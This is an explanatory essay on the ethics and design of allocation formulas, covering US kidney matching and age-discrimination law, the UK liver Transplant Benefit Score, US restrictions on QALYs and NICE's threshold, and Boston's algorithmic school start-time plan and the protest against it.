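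The figure of 8,380 extra life-years also overstates the benefit of the new rules, because it includes years that patients would have lived on dialysis anyway. The OPTN's totals, 136,296 under the old rules and 144,676 under the new ones, match the number of transplants in each simulation multiplied by the median number of years recipients lived afterwards. The median gain over staying on the list rose only from 5.01 to 5.27 years. Multiplying by those gains instead gives about 2,100 extra life-years, a quarter of 8,380. A rule can raise the total years lived after transplant just by selecting people who would live a long time with or without one.

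The adopted rule does lean that way, because it no longer subtracts survival on dialysis. It ranks patients by estimated survival after a transplant, based on their age, time on dialysis, diabetes and any earlier transplant. These predictions are rough. The formula correctly predicts which of two patients will live longer about 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. OPTN defends it by arguing that it only sorts patients into two broad groups, and that even a model with every available variable would reach only about 71 per cent.

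Age largely determines who is in the favoured group. In Friedewald's figures, the group included 97 per cent of candidates aged 18 to 25, 44 per cent of those aged 36 to 45 and 10 per cent of those aged 46 to 55. It included nobody over 55, although that age group made up 46 per cent of the adults on the list.

### Did the law forbid the goal?

The Age Discrimination Act of 1975 prohibits programmes that receive federal money from excluding people or treating them worse because of their age. *Kidney Allocation and the Limits of the Age Discrimination Act* (Eidelson, 2013) examines whether longevity matching fits one of the Act's exceptions. A programme may use age when this is necessary for its "normal operation" or for an objective written into a statute. Under the regulations, age must be a reasonable stand-in for something the programme needs to know but that would be impractical to measure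 directly.

Federal officials had told the committee that age could stand in for facts missing from the OPTN's database, such as heart disease. The OPTN also had a reason to estimate how long a patient will live, because it must seek "the best use of donated organs" and avoid wasting them under its regulations. Eidelson concluded that longevity matching was "likely legal", but called his conclusions tentative because courts had hardly ever interpreted the exception.

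Allocating organs by years of life gained faces an awkward precedent from 1979, when the government issued its regulations and discussed a medical school that turned away applicants over 35 because they would practise for fewer years. The school could not use the exception, because its basic objective was to train competent doctors and broad ideas of efficiency couldn't justify excluding people by age. Eidelson answers that the OPTN, unlike the school, is explicitly instructed to use its organs well. That distinction seems fair, although the law also requires the OPTN to distribute organs "equitably" and doesn't define the word.

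The officials objected to the 15-year band because they thought it arbitrary. A patient 16 years from the donor's age is hardly different, medically, from one 14 years away. (Eidelson attributes the complaint to the health department's civil rights office, whereas Friedewald told KFF Health News that it came from the Justice Department.) But longevity matching has the same problem. Some patients just outside the favoured 20 per cent would be in it if they were a year younger, though they hardly differ medically from those who qualify. Eidelson suspects that officials were more lenient towards longevity matching because its formula placed age among medical facts like diabetes. He also suggests a kinder explanation, that using age indirectly is less insulting to older people.

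The law did not forbid maximising life-years. LYFT had already drawn criticism at a public forum in January 2009, more than two years before the legal warning. Removing the age bands in response to the warning cut the projected gain from 15,223 life-years to 8,380.

### A liver score that counts only five years

Britain has gone further than the United States in ranking patients by predicted benefit. Since 20 March 2018, most adults waiting for a liver from a brain-dead donor have been on one national list, ordered by a Transplant Benefit Score. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a methods paper from 2021, defines the score as predicted survival over the five years after a transplant minus predicted survival over five years on the waiting list. The calculation uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions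 in Organ Allocation?* Each liver is offered first to the compatible patient with the highest score.

The five-year limit can reverse a ranking. Suppose patient A would live 5 years without a transplant and 35 with one, while patient B would live 2 years without and 14 with. Over their whole lives, A gains 30 years and B gains 12. If only the next five years count, A survives all five either way and gains nothing, while B gains 3.

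| Years counted | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 | 5 | 8 |
| 17 | 12 | 12 |
| 20 | 15 | 12 |
| All | 30 | 12 |

Raising the limit to ten years would not help A, who overtakes B only when the limit exceeds 17 years. The example gives each patient a single known lifespan, while the real score uses their chances of dying at different times. A real patient A would score a little above zero, because some people like A die within five years.

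In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain that about 85 per cent of recipients survive five years, so nearly every group has a predicted survival after transplant of about 4.5 years out of 5. Because this figure hardly varies, the score ranks patients mostly by how soon they would die without a transplant, although the main argument for replacing the old system was that the new one would take survival after transplant into account.

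A 2024 study tested the score on 1,808 patients from Scotland's liver transplant unit. Patients over 60 were as ill as those aged 25 to 49 by the usual measures, but their median score was 1,317 days, compared with 706 for the younger group. Predicted survival after a transplant was almost the same, at 1,599 days for the older group and 1,573 for the younger. The scores differed because predicted survival without a transplant was 263 days for the older patients and 861 for the younger. If those predictions are right, the older patients were in more danger, and treating the sickest first would favour them too. The researchers warned that the waiting-list data might be biased.

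In 2023 the *Financial Times* reported the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, who learned by accident that the score existed. Her liver doctors knew little about it. When she asked the health service to explain, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. Doctors could not override the score, and she had no way to appeal. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough to get priority, however ill they were.

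### The designers' defence

In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues simulated three ways of allocating livers: by expected survival on the waiting list, by expected survival after transplant, and by the difference between the two. They judged the difference best, based on waiting-list deaths and total years of life. In the first two years of the real scheme, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, patients lived longer after joining the list, and survival after transplant was no worse. Survival from the day of joining the list is a sensible test because nobody can improve it just by giving livers to the healthiest patients.

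This is good evidence that the 2018 reform saved lives, but weaker evidence for the score itself. Britain moved from regional to national sharing at the same time, which would have helped very ill patients in areas short of livers. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that this change, or a better estimate of who was about to die, explains the improvement. A count of deaths also doesn't measure the harm that young patients complain of, because it weighs the death of a 25-year-old the same as that of a 65-year-old, though some people would regard that as a merit.

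The young may also gain less than the example of A and B suggests. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares patients who had transplants with those who did not, and puts the benefit at 4.9 years for those aged 18 to 29, 6.4 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.3 for those aged 50 to 69 and 3.7 for those over 70. But these averages also leave out any years gained after a fixed point, so they can miss decades of later life.

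The designers understandably used five years because they had plenty of data for that period and little for longer ones. They were less cautious in estimating survival without a transplant. Few patients are still waiting for a liver after two years, and a working group that met from 2019 found so little real data beyond that point that it replaced part of the model with a survival curve estimated from other registries. Estimating a few missing years is safer than estimating thirty, but setting every year after the fifth to zero is also an estimate, and a very bad one for a 25-year-old.

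The working group had formed because few livers were going to patients with cancer. The score predicted that a patient with liver cancer would live longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without cancer. The designers had fitted separate models to the two groups, which made the error hard to spot. A 2022 revision corrected the error but kept the five-year limit. In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group had warned about the limit and explained why it would count against young adults.

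Narayanan and colleagues suggest collecting better long-term data, adding a constraint on recipients' ages, or removing age from the formula. They like the last of these least. A reader commented on their article that the old British system also used a statistical formula, and that any shortage forces someone to choose a rule. Narayanan and colleagues mostly agree, since they accept that doctors can't rank a national list by hand.

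Five-year survival is a poor proxy for lifetime survival, so someone who wants to maximise life-years can blame the proxy for the trouble in Britain. But removing the five-year limit would make the score much like LYFT, and older patients would object instead.

### Should anyone maximise life-years?

Allocating organs by years of life gained can save more years of life. If a surgeon gives an organ to someone who gains 12 years when another patient would have gained 30, 18 years of life are lost. People who didn't know how old they would be when their kidneys failed might well choose the rule that gave them the longest life on average. Favouring the young also differs from favouring one race, because everyone who grows old was once young. But people who are already old when the rule changes never had the benefit of it. David Robinson, who studied how the kidney rules were made, recounts an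 objection from a patient with an inherited kidney disease. Healthy habits had kept the patient's own kidneys working for longer, so the patient would join the queue older and have a lower priority.

Many people who want to favour the young care more about each person getting a fair share of life than about the total years gained. On this view, a patient of 25 has a stronger claim than a patient of 60 because the younger patient has had less life. The two aims usually lead to the same choice. But if the younger patient would gain 8 years and the older one 12, maximising life-years would favour the older patient, despite the younger one's claim to a fair share. Trivedi's patients also complained on other grounds, pointing out that young patients are often born with liver disease, whereas older patients more often get it from drinking. A score based on survival ignores this difference, though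 many doctors would be glad not to judge their patients' habits.

Others think that each patient has an equal claim, because each stands to lose all the life they have left. Older kidney patients still have a lot to lose. In *Estimating the Benefit of Transplant Over Dialysis in Candidates Over 55 Years*, Stedman, Ahearn and colleagues (2025) found that a transplant adds about 5 years to their lives. Eidelson adds that a public rule can be insulting even if it is rational. In 2002 the Environmental Protection Agency valued saving a person over 70 at more than a third less than saving a younger person, and pensioners came to one of its meetings wearing price tags that read "Seniors on Sale, 37% Off". The agency had said only that saving old people was worth less, not that the people themselves were, but Eidelson finds the difference "very thin indeed".

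Unlike the queue at the physiotherapy clinic, a long queue for kidneys favours patients who can survive the wait, even when all have equal claims. Friedewald, quoted in The Hospitalist, called "first come, first served" a "complete fallacy" for kidneys because some patients die before they reach the front. A lottery would avoid this bias, but it would still give 20-year-olds kidneys that wear out.

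A sickest-first rule allocates organs by need, giving the next one to whoever is most likely to die without it. This makes sense for livers because no treatment can replace a failed liver for years, the way dialysis can replace failed kidneys. But *Benefit in liver transplantation* notes that the most urgent patients are extremely ill by the time they get an organ and often do worse afterwards. The kidney committee rejected the rule because patients who could gain a great deal would have to deteriorate on dialysis before their turn came.

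The most general objection to maximising a total, known as the separateness of persons, comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who wrote in 1971 that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". A person can sensibly accept a bad year now for two good ones later, but if the good years go to someone else, they don't compensate the person who had the bad one.

The objection to adding up life years across patients is weaker when only one of two patients, A and B, can receive an organ. A, who would lose 30 years without it, has a stronger personal complaint than B, who would lose 12. The objection is stronger when the total combines small gains to many people. Suppose better matching gives ten patients 2 more years each but takes 15 years from an eleventh. The total rises by 5 years, but none of the ten had as much at stake as the eleventh. Longevity matching partly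 fits this pattern, since it raised the projected median gain per transplant by about three months.

Under longevity matching, older patients mostly lose priority for the longest-lasting kidneys. They can still get others, and in the projections people over 50 received about half of all transplants. Eidelson cites two writers on transplant ethics, Ross and Thistlethwaite, who argue that patients are entitled to an equal chance of a kidney, but not of one that will last equally long. If they are right, the 2014 rule is defensible, but the version of LYFT that left patients over 50 with a tenth of the transplants is not.

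### What public comment and simulation contributed

Robinson interviewed ten experts about the kidney redesign, including the surgeon who chaired the committee. According to Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), Robinson thinks public input improved agreement on a fair process, but legal and political authorities limited what it could do. Public input mostly influenced the early years, when critics helped turn the committee away from LYFT. By the last round in 2012, less was left to decide. The committee received sixteen comments on the survival formula, with doubts about its accuracy and its use of age, among other things, and sent it to the board unchanged.

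The committee reviewed more than 50 simulation runs and published results, which gave participants specific predictions to argue about. Anyone could see that LYFT would add the most years of life and would take the most transplants away from older patients. The committee also dropped at least one idea because of the simulations. It had considered sorting patients and kidneys into five quality bands and matching them band by band, but found that people in different bands would wait for very different lengths of time.

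However, people can't choose between life-years and older patients' access from numbers alone, and focusing on numbers can lead them to overlook whatever nobody is counting. The headline figure of 8,380 made the net gain seem much larger than it was. Robinson adds that while everyone argued about age and race, few people looked at the boundaries of the territories the OPTN used for sharing organs, although waiting times could differ twentyfold between territories. Those boundaries became a major issue only in 2017, when Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued. The network later replaced them with circles around each donor's hospital.

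The process was also slow. It took about ten years, and Narayanan and colleagues point out that a far worse system stayed in place throughout. By the OPTN's projection, each year of delay lost 8,380 years of life, or about 2,100 if only the net gain counts. Anyone who defends the public consultation because it made the final rule more legitimate has to think the added legitimacy was worth a loss on that scale.

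Britain also consulted people, and the patient group's 2015 warning was more precise than most of what the Americans heard. The designers still launched the score with the five-year limit. In a 2024 paper discussing the score's limitations, they mentioned the limit but not its effect on the young. Narayanan and colleagues think a country may adopt the goal of maximising life-years, but through a democratic decision and not because it is easy to calculate. In Britain, the Liver Advisory Group, a committee that meets every six months, has the power to change the score.

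## The American restriction on the quality-adjusted life year

The quality-adjusted life year (QALY), used across medicine, discounts years in poor health much as LYFT, the kidney measure, discounted years on dialysis. Analysts give each state of health a weight between 0 (death) and 1 (full health), then multiply that weight by the years a person spends in that state. Five years at a weight of 0.8 equal 4 QALYs, the same as four years in full health.

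The QALY lets officials compare a hip replacement, which mostly makes life more comfortable, with a cancer drug that prolongs it. A treatment's cost per QALY is its extra cost divided by the extra QALYs it brings. A health service can set a threshold and pay only for treatments that cost less per QALY. If it buys the cheapest QALYs first, it gets as many as its budget allows. England openly uses such a threshold for new medicines, but American law forbids one in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities.

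### How one drug earns two scores

Suppose a drug costs $300,000 per patient and adds ten years of life. Patients who are otherwise in full health gain 10 QALYs, at $30,000 each. For patients with a lasting disability that the drug doesn't treat, analysts count each year as 0.6 QALYs, so they gain only 6, at $50,000 each. An insurer that pays up to $40,000 per QALY would cover the first group and refuse the second, although every patient would live ten years longer with the drug.

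Agencies usually assess a drug for everyone with a disease, so they would rarely refuse one disabled patient within a group they had approved. The discount does most harm when the disease is itself disabling. If a drug keeps people with a muscle-wasting disease alive for ten more years without restoring their strength, its maker has to cut the price to $240,000 to meet the threshold, or those patients go without it. In 1987 the British philosopher John Harris called this "double jeopardy", because people who already have the bad luck to be disabled then get lower priority for life-saving treatment.

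### From Oregon to the Affordable Care Act

Oregon ran into this objection in 1992. Medicaid insures people on low incomes, and states run it with federal money and under federal rules. Oregon wanted to cover more people by paying for fewer treatments. In 1989 a state commission began consulting the public, which *The Moral Justifications of Disability Discrimination in Health Care Allocation* (Albertsen, Hallsson and Nielsen, 2025) calls a famous example of priority setting. The commission ranked several hundred treatments, and the legislature would pay for as many as the budget allowed, starting from the top. An early draft based on cost-effectiveness put some minor treatments above life-saving ones, so the commission rearranged the list by hand.

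In August 1992 the federal health department refused to approve the plan. The ranking relied partly on a telephone survey in which Oregonians rated how bad it would be to live with various symptoms and limitations. The department objected that these ratings valued disabled people's lives less than other people's, which could violate the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. Oregon removed the ratings, and the department approved a revised plan in 1993.

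In Roll Call's *Congress should ban metric that devalues people with disabilities* (2026), former members of Congress Cathy McMorris Rodgers and Tony Coelho recall a Republican administration telling states that it would be illegal to use QALYs in coverage decisions. The 1992 decision was narrower than this suggests. The department ruled on one state's plan, and by then the plan's list was no longer ordered by cost-effectiveness alone.

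The Affordable Care Act of 2010, President Obama's health insurance reform, restricts the use of the quality-adjusted life year. It also created the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, which pays for studies comparing treatments. According to the Social Security Administration's *Limitations on Certain Uses of Comparative Clinical Effectiveness Research*, the institute may not "develop or employ a dollars-per-quality adjusted life year" as a threshold for deciding what care is cost-effective or recommended. The health secretary may not use such a measure "as a threshold to determine coverage, reimbursement, or incentive programs" in Medicare. Both bans also cover any similar measure that values a life less because of a disability.

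The restriction applies to only two bodies, and only when they use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY) as a threshold. It does not stop a university or a private insurer from calculating a QALY, or a state from using one in Medicaid. McMorris Rodgers and Coelho complain that the health service for military veterans can also use the measure.

A neighbouring clause bars Medicare from using the institute's research in a way that treats extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as less valuable than extending someone else's. Medicare may still compare how well different treatments prolong such a person's life. Officials can therefore consider that a drug adds fewer years for 80-year-olds, as long as they don't value each of those years less.

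### The 2024 rule and the bills in Congress

In May 2024, the federal health department extended the restriction to many more organisations with a rule under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which prohibits disability discrimination in federally funded programmes. *Value assessment methods* (2024), the relevant provision in the Code of Federal Regulations, applies to any recipient of the department's money, such as a hospital or a state Medicaid agency, and bars recipients from denying or limiting care by using a tool that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability".

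The provision does not name the QALY, which suited the Alliance for Aging Research (2023). It had told the department that banning only the QALY would leave similar methods available. But the provision covers only life extension. The Partnership to Improve Patient Care, or PIPC (2023), an advocacy coalition that Coelho chairs, had pointed out that the Affordable Care Act does not have this limit. A Medicaid agency can apparently still use QALYs to judge an arthritis drug that relieves pain without prolonging life.

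Texas and four other states sued over the 2024 rule. In September 2026 a federal judge approved a settlement that removed the rule's requirements on caring for disabled people in the community rather than in institutions. According to DREDF's *National Disability Organizations Condemn the Federal Government's Abandonment of Its Commitment* (2026), a joint statement by disability groups, the judge's order leaves the rest of the rule unchanged, which would include the provision on value assessment.

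In February 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the Medicare restriction to all federal health programmes, but it did not become law. Its successor is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025* (2025). In January 2026, McMorris Rodgers and Coelho were still urging a House committee to give it a hearing.

| Source of the ban | Who must comply | What they may not do |
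|---|---|---|
| Affordable Care Act, 2010 | The research institute | Use a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what care is cost-effective or recommended |
| Affordable Care Act, 2010 | The health secretary | Use such a threshold for coverage, payment or incentives in Medicare |
| Disability rule, 2024 | Anyone receiving the health department's money | Deny or limit care with a tool that discounts added life because of disability |
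| 2025 bill, not law | Federal agencies, states, and private Medicare and Medicaid plans | Use a cost-per-QALY threshold in any federal health programme |

The bill would also forbid any similar threshold that treats extending an elderly person's life as less valuable than extending a younger person's. A court might apply this ban even to a plain count of life-years, because saving an 80-year-old usually adds fewer of them than saving a child. The bill presupposes that QALYs harm people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, and calls for a yearly report from government auditors on how they do so.

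### England's published threshold

Britain founded the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, or NICE, in 1999 to advise the health service in England on which treatments are worth their cost. NICE estimates how many more QALYs each new medicine provides than current treatment. For most of its history, its standard threshold was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. In April 2026 this rose to £25,000 to £35,000, the first time a government had changed it.

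NICE's committees consider the strength of the evidence as well as the threshold, and they can accept higher prices for the most severe diseases, which may offset the discount for some disabling ones. The threshold for treatments of ultra-rare diseases ranges from £100,000 to £300,000. NICE recommends 91 per cent of the treatments it evaluates, about 70 a year, and expects the higher threshold to add three to five. The change does not apply to medicines NICE had already rejected, but companies can ask for a new appraisal if they have a good reason, such as significant new evidence.

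Ministers made this decision, and NICE thinks they should, because taxpayers fund the service and an elected government ought to decide how much it spends. The health minister Baroness Merron explained in *Prescription Drugs* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, that the government agreed to the new level as part of a pharmaceuticals trade deal with the United States. The level therefore did not come purely from a judgement about English patients. American officials had negotiated over a threshold in England that they could not lawfully set in Medicare.

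### How foreign QALYs could affect Medicare prices

The QALY may also influence American prices indirectly. On 30 September 2026 the agency that runs Medicare completed a rule for an experiment called GLOBE, which will make drug companies pay rebates on certain drugs that cost more in the United States than in economically comparable countries. According to Mondaq's *CMS Finalizes Mandatory GLOBE Model Implementing Most Favored Nation Drug Pricing* (2026), the rebate period starts in April 2027 and the experiment covers about a quarter of patients in traditional Medicare. The 19 comparison countries include the United Kingdom, where companies set prices knowing what NICE will accept.

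PIPC (2026) told the agency that GLOBE appears to violate the Affordable Care Act's ban. The ban's wording makes this hard to argue, because Medicare would be comparing prices, not applying a QALY threshold of its own. But PIPC has a point about the effect. If a foreign agency's threshold lowers a drug's price, and Medicare ties its payments to that price, the threshold helps determine what Medicare pays.

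The USC Schaeffer Center's *GLOBE Model Comment Letter* (2026) objects that GLOBE hands decisions about American prices to foreign governments with different values. This objection is about authority, so it would stand even if every foreign QALY were accurate. Exemptions leave only four manufacturers affected and reduce the expected savings from $11.9 billion to $440 million, according to the National Law Review's *GLOBE Model Final Rule Drops* (2026), so GLOBE will be only a small test of the objection. The drug industry's main lobbying group has nevertheless gone to court, as Kansteiner (2026) reported in *PhRMA launches new legal challenge as CMS brings 'most favored nation' pricing*.

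### Wrong weights or a wrong goal?

Disability advocates object partly to who supplies the weights. *Moving to Personalized Medicine Requires Personalized Health Plans* notes that analysts generally ask people without disabilities, who expect life with a disability to be worse than people living with one report. Analysts could fix this fault in the measure by asking people who have the disability.

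Unfortunately, the better weights would make treatments for disability look less worthwhile. Suppose the public rates life with a certain disability at 0.6, while people who have it rate it at 0.9. With the higher weight, ten extra years of life with the disability count for 9 QALYs instead of 6. But a treatment that removes the disability for ten years gains 1 QALY instead of 4, because the patients already rated their lives close to full health.

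An alternative measure, equal value of life years gained, gives every added year the same weight and so avoids the discount. The last column of the table shows its simplest form, in which each added year counts as 1.

| What the treatment does | QALYs at a weight of 0.6 | QALYs at a weight of 0.9 | Added years, all equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds ten years with the disability | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Removes the disability for ten years the patient would have lived anyway | 4 | 1 | 0 |
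| Adds ten years and removes the disability | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Under the simple version, a treatment that improves quality of life without extending it scores zero. Some versions also count quality gains in the years the patient would have lived anyway, so this treatment scores above zero. They still give the first and third treatments the same score, although most patients would much prefer the third.

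The deeper objection is to the goal, so more accurate weights would not answer it. A woman who has pain every day, and rates her own life at 0.6, may want her next ten years as much as anyone else wants theirs. Her rating supports treating her pain, but it is a poor reason to spend less on keeping her alive. McMorris Rodgers, who has a child with Down syndrome, and Coelho, who has epilepsy, argue on these grounds that nobody's life should count for less because of a disability.

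The QALY may discriminate indirectly even though its formula applies the same arithmetic to everybody. *Cost-Effectiveness and the Distinction Between Quantitative and Qualitative Disability Discrimination* defines indirect discrimination as imposing disadvantages on a group that are disproportionate to the benefits for others. Whether the discount discriminates in this sense therefore depends partly on how much other patients gain from it.

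In the example, the discount gives patients as a group no extra years. With $6 million, an insurer can treat 20 patients at $300,000 each and add 200 years of life, whichever group they belong to. The only effect of ignoring the disability is that some of those years go to people in worse health. The discount is hardest to defend in cases like this, where the drug costs the same and adds the same number of years for both groups.

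### The budget remains

Comparing costs is much easier to defend. Suppose another drug also costs $300,000 but adds only one year of life. Spending the $6 million on it would add 20 years of life instead of 200, and forbidding officials to compare the two drugs would not prevent the loss of the other 180.

Raising a threshold also harms other patients when the budget is fixed. In 2015 Karl Claxton and colleagues at the University of York estimated that the English health service gained a QALY for roughly every £13,000 it spent on existing care. If they are right, each QALY bought with a new medicine at £35,000 uses money that could have brought other patients about 2.7 QALYs. Because those patients rarely know they have lost anything, they do not lobby.

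The Affordable Care Act, read literally, would let Medicare set a threshold in dollars per year of life, with every year counted equally. Medicare has no such threshold, so concern about disabled people cannot be the only reason. Many Americans also fear any official limit on care, and drug companies can charge more without a threshold.

Without a threshold, the limits on care are harder to see. The section of the law that restricts the QALY also preserves Medicare's ability to vary patients' charges according to cost. A patient who can't afford the charge may go without a treatment, and no official has to explain why it wasn't worth paying for. Albertsen and colleagues note that some health systems ration informally at the bedside, where a doctor's assumptions about disability can do the same harm as a low QALY weight. The 2024 rule also prohibits discrimination in treatment, but a patient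 has to discover it before challenging it.

NICE publishes its threshold, so anyone can work out how much a low weight disadvantages a group of patients. The National Council on Disability, a federal advisory body, used coverage denials in countries that use QALYs as evidence against adopting the measure in the United States. It would have had more trouble finding such evidence about unrecorded decisions. Still, publishing an unfair discount doesn't make it fair, and it can be insulting to give some people's added years less weight in an official figure.

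The 2024 rule fits the disability argument better than a ban on cost-per-QALY thresholds, because it forbids discounting added years of life on the basis of disability but still lets officials compare costs. The rule is a constraint, like the clinic's minimum number of appointments for villagers. A Medicaid agency that can't afford both of two drugs may not reject one because its patients are disabled, but it still needs some other reason to choose between them.

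## School start times in Boston and San Francisco

In 2017, Boston's school district tried to introduce a timetable that would have let teenagers sleep later, sent young children home earlier, saved money on buses and shared out the most popular start times more fairly. Few people in the city objected to these goals, whereas disability groups objected to the goal of maximising QALYs. But the district shelved the timetable two weeks after the School Committee, its governing body, had voted unanimously for the change.

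A Boston school bus can serve up to three schools in a morning, one at a time, if they start at different times. Most of the city's 125 public schools therefore started around 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30. A single start time would have made transport much more expensive, according to Boston.com's *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), and changing even one school's start time could disrupt other schools' buses.

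*From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) reports that most of Boston's school start times dated from 1990. A policy required schools to swap start times every five years, but the district never enforced it. By 2017, 74 per cent of high school students started before 8:00, although the American Academy of Pediatrics recommends 8:30 or later for teenagers. A third of elementary pupils finished after 4:00. Elementary schools tended to start later in richer neighbourhoods, and poorer high school students were more likely than others to start before 7:30.

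The health case for the change was fairly good. *Changing school start times*, a study of sleep in primary and secondary students, found that secondary students slept longer when school started at 8:30 or later. Its results also support starting primary school earlier, which many districts must do to free up buses, but the researchers did not know how early was too early.

### Fifty fewer buses

The district began with its bus routes, which staff had been drawing by hand, and held a competition to redesign them. Dimitris Bertsimas of MIT and his doctoral students Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin won with a four-step algorithm.

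The program assigns students to stops, using as few stops as it can without making anyone walk too far. It then builds a large set of possible trips for each school. It starts each trip at a random stop and repeatedly adds the stop that lengthens the trip least, until the bus is full or the ride would be too long. Finally, it selects the fewest trips from this set that together reach every stop.

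The algorithm repeats the second step with different priorities to give each school several plans, some with fewer, longer trips and others with more, shorter ones. The third step picks one plan per school so that the district needs as few buses as possible. Extra trips can help the district even if they look wasteful for one school, because a bus that finishes a short trip has time to serve another school. In simulations, using two plans per school instead of one reduced the number of buses by about 20 per cent. The last step gives each bus its schedule for the day.

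With start times unchanged, the full solution needed 530 buses, down from 650 with hand-drawn routes. Bertsimas and colleagues estimated that this would save $10 million to $15 million a year. To ease the transition, the district removed only 50 buses in the first year, which saved about $5 million. The average ride stayed at around 23 minutes. Route Fifty (2019) reported that staff still adjust the computer's routes and deal with drivers, principals and parents.

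### A cost for each pair of schools

Better routes can save only a limited amount if schools' start times make it hard to share buses. With three possible start times for each of 125 schools, there are more than 10⁵⁹ timetables, too many to plan bus routes for each. The MIT team therefore estimated a timetable's cost quickly by scoring every pair of schools on how easily they could share buses.

Suppose a bus finishes its trip to school A at 7:30. A trip for school B takes 40 minutes, and its first stop is a 10-minute drive from A. The team treats two trips as a good match only if the gap between them is less than a limit, say 30 minutes. The pair's score is −(30 − gap) / 30 if the bus can make both trips, and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better.

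| School B starts at | Its trip begins at | Gap after the trip to A | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:10 | 7:30 | 0 minutes, too short for the drive | 0 |
| 8:20 | 7:40 | 10 minutes | −0.67 |
| 8:30 | 7:50 | 20 minutes | −0.33 |
| 9:30 | 8:50 | 80 minutes | 0 |

On this measure, B should start at 8:20. For two real schools, the team adds up these costs over every trip in every plan for both schools. The team found that considering only pairs of schools put too few schools at the start and end of the morning, which wastes buses that could have served three schools in a row. It corrected for this by adding a small reward for spreading out start times.

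Other aims take the same form. For example, a high school that starts before 8:00 can carry a penalty. Officials give each aim a weight, and the program looks for the timetable with the lowest weighted total. It begins with random start times. It then picks one or a few schools, finds the best times for them while keeping the others fixed, and repeats this step until nothing improves. The program runs this search from several starting points because it can get stuck on a timetable that is good but not the best.

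In a simulated district, the chosen timetable needed 136 buses, compared with 151 when the routes were balanced across three start times. For Boston, Bertsimas and colleagues found a timetable that needed 450 buses, 80 fewer than with better routes alone. The Boston district also had to consider things other than the number of buses.

Boston Public Schools had asked 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff how much they liked each start time. According to the district's *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), a presentation to the School Committee, the most popular times were between 8:00 and 8:30, but families disagreed even within the same school. At one large elementary school, every possible time had at least one parent who liked it and one who didn't. Bertsimas and colleagues calculated that even a small rise in average satisfaction could take dozens of extra buses. The district gave up on maximising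 satisfaction and turned to broader aims from its consultation, all to be pursued equitably: later high school starts, earlier elementary dismissals, priority for schools with many special education students, and savings to reinvest in classrooms.

The MIT team explored tens of thousands of combinations of weights, and the district chose one of the resulting timetables. The chosen timetable would have cut the share of high school students starting before 8:00 from 74 to 6 per cent, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 from 33 to 15 per cent. Bertsimas and colleagues estimated that it would free up to $18 million for classrooms.

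### Two weeks in December

On 6 December 2017, the School Committee approved a policy setting these aims for future timetables. The district published the start times the next day.

WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* reports that the Henderson School, which teaches children with and without special needs together, would open at 7:15 instead of 8:30. Lucy Karp, a three-year-old pupil there, got her breakfast slowly overnight through a feeding tube and travelled to school with a walker and a nurse. Her parents needed almost two hours to get her out of the house. The district had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile students, and parents could not understand why the Henderson's start time had changed at all.

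Seventeen schools, mostly for younger children, would open at least two hours earlier. The Mendell Elementary School would finish at 1:55 instead of 4:10, and one father there worked out that his five-year-old might have to spend 11 hours a day at school. The district suggested after-school programmes, letters to employers and transfers to other schools, but did not offer to change any school's times.

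Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, recounts the protest in her Regulatory Review article *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*. The plan would have changed start times at 84 per cent of schools. More than 8,000 people signed a petition, about 80 testified against the timetable, and parents carried signs reading "Families over algorithms". Five city councillors asked the committee to delay. Many teenagers and their parents welcomed the later high school starts, but the district never implemented the proposed times, as Delarue (2021) confirms in *Optimizing School Operations*. It did keep the new bus routes.

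### Was stability the missing objective?

Goodman thinks a plan that gave more weight to stability might have won more support, especially if it protected families with children at different schools. This was mathematically possible, and Bertsimas and colleagues list limiting change from current times among the objectives they explored with the district. But the district did not adopt this as one of its aims, so a timetable that moved a school by two hours could score as well as one that moved it by five minutes.

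In the example above, suppose school B now starts at 9:30. Moving it to 8:20 gains 0.67. If each minute of change subtracts 0.01, the 70-minute move loses 0.70, more than it gains, so B stays at 9:30. The district could instead forbid any move of more than an hour, and B would then move to 8:30. The clinic manager had the same choice between a weight and a constraint. A one-hour limit would have ruled out the Henderson's 75-minute move, however many buses it saved.

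Keeping start times stable preserves bad arrangements as well as good ones. The old times favoured families in richer neighbourhoods, and Goodman accepts that more stability would have meant less equity. The number of minutes a start time moves is also a crude measure of disruption, because a change that a parent working from home hardly notices may cause a shift worker to lose her job.

### Would a better explanation have helped?

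Joichi Ito, then a professor at MIT, thought that people who understood the timetable's aims would have agreed it was better overall than the old one. Before the project began, few parents had thought about how start times affect teenagers' sleep, according to The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018). Goodman adds that the consultation did not properly describe how far start times might move and gave families no chance to try the model.

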